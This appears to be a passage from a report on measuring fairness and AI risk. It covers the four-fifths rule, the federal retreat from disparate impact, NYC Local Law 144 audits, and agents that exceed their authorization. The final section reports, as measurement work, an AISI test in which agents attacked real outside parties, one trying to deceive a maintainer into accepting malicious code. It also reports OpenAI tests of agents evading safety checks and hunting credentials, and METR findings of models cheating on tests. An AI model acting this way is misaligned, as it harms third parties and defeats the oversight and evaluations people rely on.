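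P(C = yes | X = 0) / P(C = yes | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

C is the decision, and X is 1 for the majority group and 0 for everyone else. If the inequality holds, the data "has disparate impact". Watkins and colleagues list the changes needed to turn the 1978 rule into this formula, several of which alter the result.

- "Evidence" became a definition. The regulation says how agencies will generally regard a ratio, while the formula treats the ratio as the finding itself. The employer's defense and the search for alternatives disappear.
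- Hiring became any decision with a good and a bad outcome, such as a loan or bail.
- Several groups became two. Suppose an employer selects 50% of White applicants, 60% of Asian applicants and 30% of Black applicants. The 1978 rule compares 30% with 60% and gets 0.5. If there are equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants, the formula merges them into one group with a rate of 45%, compares this with 50%, and gets 0.9.
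- The most-selected group became the majority group. If an employer selects 30% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the 1978 rule gives 0.6. The formula gives 1.67 and detects nothing.

The last two changes are easy to undo. A program can calculate each group's rate and divide the lowest by the highest, as in the regulation. But no formula can restore the defense or the search for alternatives, because both depend on the facts of a particular job.

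Watkins and colleagues then looked at seven software toolkits that calculate fairness metrics. Six suggested an 80% threshold. Audit-AI described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", although it is not a legal requirement. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used it in a tutorial about medical spending. Aequitas counted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, and applied the same limits to other measures, such as false positive rates, though nothing in the 1978 rule supports doing so. By that standard, a tool with false positive rates of 30% and 37% for two groups passes, while one with rates of 0.1% and 0.2% fails.

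Fairlearn was the exception. It called the number a selection rate ratio, suggested no threshold, and warned about the portability trap. But Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

They estimate that people had downloaded these toolkits at least 600,000 times by February 2022. This overstates how far the mistake had spread, since more than half of the downloads were of Fairlearn, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the metric. The more serious problem is that users may draw the wrong legal conclusion from the result. Several toolkits include a "disparate impact remover", which alters the data until the ratio improves. A company might reasonably assume from the name that this removes its legal risk, but a court could still ask why the company uses its selection procedure and whether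 a better one exists.

### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of all laws and regulations to the extent they include disparate-impact liability. According to Mondaq, the EEOC told its staff to close most pending disparate-impact investigations by September 30, 2025, and to send the complainants letters allowing them to sue on their own. It kept open complaints that also alleged intentional discrimination. In October, one of the complainants sued the EEOC, arguing that the law requires it to investigate.

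In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) notes that private individuals had been unable to sue under those rules since 2001, so the change left nobody to enforce them.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in its June 9, 2026 opinion that the EEOC's Guidelines were unconstitutional. Other agencies then removed their own versions. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, dropped its references to the Guidelines in July but says it kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related. The Labor Department removed the version for federal contractors, effective October 26.

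The EEOC's version of the Guidelines matters most for private employers. On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would rescind the "interpretive" parts of the Guidelines. The text is not public, but the National Law Review expects these parts to include the guidance on identifying adverse impact, which contains the four-fifths rule. The EEOC had planned to publish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. As of December 4, there was no sign that it had published the rule. National Law Review's *Federal Employment Rules Scrapped, with More on the Chopping Block* (2026), a summary from November 11, does not list it. The Guidelines still apply to private employers until the rule takes effect.

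### The constitutional argument

The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. The government may not discriminate by race or push private employers to do so. But nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others. If employers are liable for effects alone, the argument goes, they will protect themselves by making decisions based on race.

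Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted, since it lacked strong evidence that it would lose such a suit. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate impact was constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII Is Unconstitutional*, which praises the opinion, expects that to happen soon.

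The opinion interprets disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, rather than calling for the statute to be struck down. It sets three limits. An employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. The worker must prove that the specific practice caused the gap. The worker must also prove that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost, and loses if this is reasonably debatable.

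These limits would change the law a great deal. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job-related, but Duke Power lost *Griggs* in 1971 over these kinds of requirements. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

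Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson wrote a response, abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and invents a conflict with the Constitution. In their view, Title VII does not require racial proportionality, and the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They add that disparate impact is in the text of the statute, the Supreme Court has upheld it for decades, and the opinion binds nobody outside the executive branch.

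Kim and Johnson's reading of the statute is stronger than the opinion's. A gap in selection rates never decides a case alone, because the employer can justify the practice, and Title VII expressly does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. The opinion's strongest counterargument is that justifying a practice is too expensive to be a real defense. It counts 34 "essential" items that the Guidelines require in the documentation for one common type of validation study, and says that most employers can't understand them. If that is right, an employer might find it cheaper to adjust its selection rates than to defend its test.

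This is Goodhart's law applied to hiring, and the worry is reasonable, since the company with the hiring tool could raise its ratio just by rejecting more men. How often employers do such things is an empirical question, and the opinion's evidence is mostly court cases. *Ricci* is ambiguous evidence because it shows that an employer felt the pressure, but also that the law already punishes employers who give in to it.

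The opinion never mentions the four-fifths rule. It objects to the validation requirements, which call for much the same kind of evidence as Jacobs and Wallach do. The 1978 rule meets the opinion's demand that disparate impact protect majority and minority groups equally, since it compares every group with the group that has the highest selection rate. The 2015 formula would not, because it detects a disparity only when the minority does worse.

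### What survives

Title VII has not changed, so workers can still bring disparate-impact suits in federal court. A validation study that followed the Guidelines gave employers some protection. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that rescission would remove this safe harbor but leave the liability, so employers may be more exposed in this respect. Judges may also keep using the Guidelines' principles, which draw on court precedent and decades of research on testing.

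Some states have moved in the opposite direction. On December 19, 2025, New York amended its Human Rights Law to say that a practice can be discriminatory if it "actually or predictably results in a disparate impact", whatever the employer intended. An employer can defend itself by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. The National Law Review says the amendment largely confirms what New York courts were already doing, but the state doctrine no longer depends on judges' interpretation. New Jersey has adopted disparate-impact rules that cover automated hiring tools. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and will extend disparate impact to employment generally in June 2027. A federal executive order of December 2025 claims authority to override state AI rules, so the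 provisions about AI may face a challenge.

The data could be harder to replace than the threshold. Calculating an impact ratio requires knowing how many people from each group applied and how many the employer selected. A separate EEOC proposal, still at an early stage, would end the Guidelines' requirement to keep such records. The EEOC is also trying to abolish the annual report in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. According to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), the agency sent the final rule abolishing the report for review on November 9. The report covers employees, not applicants, so it could never show selection rates, but it helped investigators see where to ask for more data.

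### Why the number spread and why it is easy to withdraw

Researchers still disagreed about how to define test fairness when four federal bodies adopted a ratio that anyone could compute from two counts per group. The rule was useful to an agency with thousands of complaints because it was simple, even though it gets some cases wrong.

The same simplicity made the rule easy to copy. A programmer can write the ratio in one line of code, but not the exceptions for small numbers or the employer's defense. A regulator who publishes a threshold should assume people will repeat it without the surrounding text, and should put the most important condition in its name. If the rule had been called the "four-fifths screening ratio," programmers would have found it harder to mistake it for a legal finding.

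Guidance is also easier to withdraw than a statute. The EEOC needs a White House review and a majority of its three commissioners to rescind its Guidelines, and it has not asked for public comment on the rule. Disparate impact under Title VII would end only if Congress amended the law or the courts struck it down or reinterpreted it. Toolkits and vendors' reports can keep using 0.8 even if the EEOC stops, and New York City's audits of hiring tools use impact ratios under the city's own law.

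Congress could have protected the four-fifths threshold by writing it into the 1991 act, but that would also have made its faults harder to correct and prevented judges from setting it aside in a case with only ten applicants. It would have been safer to require record-keeping by statute and leave the threshold in guidance. A new administration could still have dropped the threshold, but workers and state officials would have had the data to calculate the ratio themselves.

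## An audit duty in law: New York City's Local Law 144

Unlike the four-fifths rule, which helps an agency decide which employers to investigate, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their selection rates. Since July 5, 2023, the city has enforced a ban on using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has calculated the tool's impact ratios within the past year and the employer has posted them online. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

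### Which tools count

The city enacted the law in December 2021 and left the details to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. It does not cover software that only transcribes an interview. It also excludes software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite, because those people have not applied for a job yet.

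The employer must also rely on the output heavily enough. New York City's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives an example of each of the three ways this can happen:

- The output is the only factor. Résumé software decides by itself who gets an interview.
- The output has more weight than any other factor. The software and human reviewers both score applicants, and the software's score counts for more.
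- The output overrules people. Reviewers choose ten applicants, and the software then removes the ones it rates as a poor fit.

If the company with the hiring tool gives the tool's score and the recruiter's rating equal weight, the law does not apply, because the score doesn't count for more than the rating. If the score counts for 51%, the law applies. The company can therefore avoid the audit by changing one weight, without changing the software. NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes Ben Fichter, whose firm had audited tools for a few dozen vendors. He said many employers were claiming to be exempt because their tool did not entirely replace human decisions.

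### What an employer has to do

If the law does apply, the company has four duties.

1. Get an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a job with the employer or the vendor during the audit, or a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. The vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it happens.
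2. Supply data. The auditor should use records from real use of the tool, which may include other employers' records. If there are too few for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standard. Nobody may infer applicants' race or sex with software.
3. Publish a summary. It must give the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their selection rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose category is unknown. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two.
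4. Tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it uses such a tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the company does not have to offer one.

Wright and colleagues put the penalty at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not say whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. If it means one tool, the most an employer could pay is $547,500 a year.

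The law does not require the employer to do anything about a bad result, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's answers to common questions. The company could publish its ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. Women could still sue under federal, state or city discrimination law, but DCWP does not handle those claims and refers them to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

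An employer can meet the law's audit requirement even when the published result shows a large disparity. In one of the city's hypothetical examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33.

The audit covers race and sex but not age or disability, and nobody has to show that the tool picks people who do the job well. An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary explains why and still gives the selection rate. In another of the city's examples, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for 17 Native American women. They are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could leave that ratio out.

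### Scores and the median

Some tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. A vendor may have hundreds of customers with different cutoffs, so there is no single selection rate to audit. The city instead uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

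Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer interviews the ten with the highest scores.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Get an interview | 9 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0.11 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.67. That is already poor, but the ratio for the shortlist, the decision that affects people, is 0.11. If 50 men and 50 women had scored above the median, the employer could have published a perfect 1.00 with the same shortlist of nine men and one woman.

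The median can also make a tool look worse than it is in use. An employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants might use the score only to reject the bottom ten. If nine of those are women, the selection rates are 99% for men and 91% for women, and the ratio is 0.92.

The median describes the middle of the distribution, but most employers with many applicants care about the top. An auditor who knew the employer's cutoff could also calculate the ratio there. The city's requirements are a minimum, so they allow this calculation but don't require it.

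### Why silence is hard to interpret

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures can't establish widespread disobedience. An employer for which the students found nothing might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool is outside the law. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have done an audit and hidden the result, posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, or sent its notices by email. Only some of these explanations would involve breaking the law, and nobody outside the company can tell which one applies.

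Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". A researcher can count the employers that visibly comply, but can't assume that the rest of the 391 are violators. The researcher also can't calculate the compliance rate among employers that use covered tools without knowing how many of those employers there are.

Employers also often have an interest in not publishing. A published ratio of 0.5 could help an applicant's lawyer start a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the fine. Employers with good results have less to lose by publishing, which may partly explain why the published results looked so good. Across the 13 distinct reports in the study, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8.

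### What was in 116 audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had at least one of these audits.

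In this collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, which counted ratios rather than audits. The city's sample audit has 23 ratios, and if each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios in the collection came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where the groups are smaller than in comparisons of men with women and chance has more influence.

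Gerchick and colleagues found problems with the data that matter more than either percentage. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. Some of the test data was worthless as evidence. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Random scores will usually look fair to all groups, so applicants can't learn anything about the tool from them.

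An audit that uses historical data may combine records from many employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audit reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports seemed to contain some of the same results. This may well be legal, but an applicant to one of these companies can't tell how much of the audit describes that company's hiring.

The most common problem was missing demographic data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the ones who had. The invented company shows how much difference this can make. Its tool selected 60 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men. Now add 50 applicants who did not state their sex, and suppose they were all women:

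- If the tool rejected all 50, it selected 60 of 250 women (24%), and the true ratio is 0.48.
- If it selected all 50, it selected 110 of 250 women (44%), and the true ratio is 0.88.

The company would publish 0.60 in both cases. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each audit that reported the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unrealistic because it puts all the missing people in whichever group is being examined. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

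Comparing audits was difficult too. The city defines an impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it can't be higher than 1. But 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, which means their auditors had divided by some other group's rate. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Most audits also gave no version number for the tool, so a better ratio might come from a better tool or just from different applicants.

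Auditors also worried about the law. In a 2024 study by Groves and colleagues, summarized by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and feared that the vague rules would let dishonest firms pick whichever results looked best.

### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

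DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits, so they have an interest in the subject.) DCWP had not followed its formal procedure for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help, though it could have.

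The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by academics and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither review could show how many employers use a covered tool without publishing an audit, which is probably the more serious violation.

For those employers, the city relied on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The very small number of complaints DCWP received is therefore not evidence that employers were obeying the law. To complain, an applicant would also have to know that a tool had scored them, which is hard when the employer has sent no notice.

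DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators on its own initiative, or to follow up fully on the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

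### The city in 2026

The argument about resources is weaker now. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes how DCWP has become more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450. In September the agency announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help it build cases. That month it also announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay.

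On October 1, DCWP and two other city agencies issued a joint statement about automated systems. The agencies wrote that a company can't avoid responsibility "because of reliance on an algorithm, AI, or other technology", as quoted in Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Later that month, DCWP proposed a rule applying the same principle to consumer protection.

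Little of this has reached Local Law 144 so far. WilmerHale's article of November 26 names it among the laws DCWP enforces but describes no case under it. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned changes on subjects such as funeral prices and hidden fees in the chapter that contains the hiring-tool rules, but no changes to those rules. The median calculation and the 51% loophole will therefore probably last until at least the middle of 2027.

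### What the law achieved

Wright and colleagues, who documented how few employers posted audits, still call the law promising. The law created paid work for algorithm auditors, and Gerchick and colleagues found 11 auditing organizations in their sample. It also created a public record that anyone can read with some effort. People know about the random test scores and the missing applicants only because the law made employers publish their audits.

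The record also makes the law easier to correct. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send each audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep a public archive. Employers would also have to keep old audits online and publish them in a standard machine-readable format that includes the tool's version number. These changes would be cheap and would have saved the researchers most of the hundreds of hours they spent. But the changes would not reveal which employers use a tool without an audit. To learn that, the city would have to require employers to declare which tools they use, including those they consider exempt.

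It is harder to say whether applicants are better off. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. That helps applicants only if the people or methods that replaced the tools are fairer, and the law does not require anyone to measure their fairness. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

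People may also mistake an audit for proof of fairness. Some early news reports said companies now had to prove their software was free of bias. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Employers and vendors choose the auditor, so an auditor who often fails tools may struggle to find customers.

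### What four states chose instead

Later state laws have mostly taken other approaches. This table draws on the National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* and *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

| State | Law | In force | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Address employment discrimination that results from automated systems |
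| California | No Robo Bosses Act | July 2027 | Requires a person to take part in decisions to discipline or fire, and notice to the worker if the employer relied mainly on a tool |
| Illinois | HB 3773 | January 2026 | Bans AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, bans zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, and requires notice |
| Connecticut | AI Responsibility and Transparency Act | October 2026 | Regulates automated employment decisions within a broad AI law |
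| Colorado | SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Regulates automated tools in "consequential decisions", with lighter duties than the 2024 act it replaced |

As the National Law Review describes them, none of these laws centers on a published annual audit. Illinois's law differs most from New York City's. It prohibits discriminatory results, which the city only requires employers to disclose, but it does not require employers to publish selection rates. An applicant in Illinois therefore has a stronger legal claim but less evidence to support it. The two approaches would work better together, because a published ratio could help an applicant decide whether to sue.

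In 2024, Colorado passed a more demanding law, which would have required employers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, assess the risks of their tools and notify the people affected. According to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, the state postponed the law from February to June 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. A federal court halted enforcement that month, and the legislature replaced the law in May, before it took effect. Local Law 144 requires much less of employers, which may be one reason it has lasted more than three years.

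Congress could still override some state and local laws. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would stop states, for three years, from regulating the development of AI models. Local Law 144 regulates employers that use a tool, not the companies that develop it, so such a ban would probably leave the law in place.

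## Applying the steps to a safety concern: agents that exceed their authorization

New York could order employers to publish an impact ratio because people had been arguing about selection rates since the 1960s. Most AI safety concerns have no comparable measure. One that may be ready for measurement is the concern that AI agents will do things nobody authorized. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or an email account.

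Suppose the company with the hiring tool asks an agent to arrange interviews and gives it access to the recruiter's calendar. Two managers have locked their calendars. The agent finds the password to the payroll system in an old email, logs in to see when the managers are on leave, and books every interview correctly.

### Harm and definition

The managers can complain that a program read their payroll records. The company's own complaint is that it can't safely hand over a task without knowing what the agent will access, and this holds even if nobody ever misuses the payroll data.

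The managers' complaint could be measured by counting the people harmed, and the company's by counting the times an agent exceeds its authorization. Those times are hazards, in the safety engineering terms that Rismani and colleagues borrowed. Hazards are easier to count than harms and give earlier warning, but the count doesn't show how much harm follows.

There are at least three ways to define going too far:

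- The agent breaks an explicit prohibition. The payroll login would not count, because nobody thought to forbid it.
- The agent does anything its instructions don't permit. This would also count looking up the date of a public holiday.
- The agent does something that the person who set the task would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines the second-highest of its severity levels in roughly this way.

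The standard based on objections fits both complaints best, but somebody has to judge each case. A list of prohibitions is easier to apply, but it will always have gaps for the same reason contracts do.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), had to draw this line after a test in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, published that August, AISI gave agents based on seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI counted 19 actions, across 10 runs, that agents took against real people or organizations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software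 project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code.

AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack and had named several systems as off limits, but it had not told them how they could use the internet (OpenAI, 2026). AISI still considered the actions unsanctioned because it had meant to authorize attacks only inside the simulated networks. If only breaches of an explicit prohibition counted, the total might be much lower than 19.

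Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The same records support several other figures:

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | 19, or 15.6 per 100 runs |
| Runs with at least one | 10 of 122 (8.2%) |
| The same, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (20.9%) |
| The same, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (2.9%) |
| The same, the other five models | 0 of 44 |
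| Real-world harms that AISI found | 0 |

The 8.2% depends on how often AISI ran each model. If AISI had run all seven models equally often and their individual rates had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 3.4%. Likewise, IBM's overall error rate in Gender Shades depended on the mix of faces.

Counting actions or runs also ignores severity. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions was to expose a server that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody contacted from the internet. The count of 19 gives this the same weight as an attempt to deceive the maintainer of a public project. Counting only actual harm gives zero, which leaves out near misses. AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert, so the zero reflects their vigilance as well as the agents' behavior.

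The interval is also too narrow, because the calculation assumes the runs were independent. One agent left accounts and materials online, along with an offer to collaborate, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval would be 3.6% to 17.8%. Because the runs were not independent, the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is also a poor basis for ranking them.

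### From the test to ordinary use

Users of these models normally have the developers' filters on and rarely ask for a break-in. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, which led the agent to wrongly treat the exercise as impossible to solve within the rules. Agents also exceeded their authorization in some runs with correct instructions, so the misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

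AISI later simulated the same situation with GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, and varied the instructions. Astra took malicious action outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. These rates differ by a factor of 30, so a rate published without the instructions could mislead readers.

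OpenAI also ran its own tests of roughly the same concern:

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety check has just blocked an action | Retrying it or getting around the check | 5% | 0% |
| The agent meets an access error or a warning | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking problem, with an easier target that is off limits | Attacking the easier target | 55.4% | 0% |
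| Simulated office work with traps | Any of several unintended outcomes, such as an unauthorized payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Simulated everyday coding at OpenAI | An action that a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate is nearly 500 times as high in one row as in another. The rows cover different situations, most of which OpenAI designed to provoke failures, so the results don't contradict each other. Anyone who quotes a single figure for "how often GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds its authorization" has therefore chosen a situation, even if they don't say so.

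The coding test comes closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, had each model redo the last step with simulated tools, and used another model to grade the results for severity. The grader flagged 73 serious cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra, a drop of 53%. Milder flags fell by only 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, and Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. The test still covers only one company's engineers, and OpenAI presents it as evidence about its internal use, not the public's.

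### Three time horizons for one model

The rule for scoring a run can matter as much as the situation. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows, so cheating is a way of exceeding authorization.

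| How METR treats a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, and tasks of this length are beyond its 50% horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and they are well within it. If the tester discards the four runs with cheating, the rate is 50% (three of six), and they are exactly at it. The scoring choice matters most for long tasks because there are so few of them. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

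In the COMPAS dispute, too, each side used a figure that addressed a reasonable question. An employer who wants to know how much acceptable work the model can do would count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means would count it as success, though a bug in a test may have no equivalent outside it. Discarding the runs where the model cheated assumes it would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, which is as doubtful as assuming that applicants who don't state their sex are like those who do.

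Chouldechova's proof has no counterpart for METR's three values, which would coincide if the model stopped cheating. METR could also bring them closer by repairing the tasks that allow cheating and adding more long tasks. The choice of fairness definition also affects which people bear more of the mistakes, whereas METR's scoring rule doesn't divide a burden between groups. Finally, METR calls none of its three values robust, while ProPublica's percentages needed no such caveat as a description of its data.

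### Refusal rates and real harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only risks that the designers specified in advance, and 166 (79%) report only or mainly the share of items a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In 143, the model answers a single message, so these benchmarks can't show what an agent does over hours of work. Yu and colleagues treat the counts as indicative because they classified the benchmarks by hand.

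AISI's test illustrates the problem with predefined risks. The exercise measured hacking skill, and AISI found the unsanctioned actions only because its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. A refusal benchmark would have missed them too, because the agents had a legitimate task and no reason to refuse it.

Yu and colleagues also argue that safety scores are proxies of proxies. A designer starts with an idea such as preventing violence, writes prompts to represent it, and reduces the model's answers to a refusal rate. Each step can lose part of the original meaning, as happened when stereotype benchmarks reduced a concern about stereotyping to pairs of sentences. For example, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

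They suggest repairing one link by multiplying the share of requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Here is their example for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku:

| Type of request | Not refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Not refused, per million real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,010 |
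| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |

(The printed results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the paper's own inputs. These are the recalculated values.)

The correction strengthens the argument. In the printed version, violence ranks first both before and after the adjustment. With the arithmetic corrected, sexual content ranks first after the adjustment, so a developer who relied on refusal rates would have worked on the less common problem first.

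But the adjusted numbers still don't measure harm. One bad answer about self-harm could matter more than a thousand sexual stories. The formula also assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, and that halving the failure rate halves the exposure. Yu and colleagues say nobody has validated this sort of proportionality.

OpenAI's results allow a rough test of how much information is lost through a chain of proxies. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all five situations in the earlier table, but the size of the improvement varied: failures fell by 100% in the hacking test and by 53% in everyday coding. This suggests that a distant proxy can help a developer tell which of two versions of a model is safer, but not how much safer. The evidence is limited because it covers only two models, and OpenAI ran the tests itself and penalizes cheating in training.

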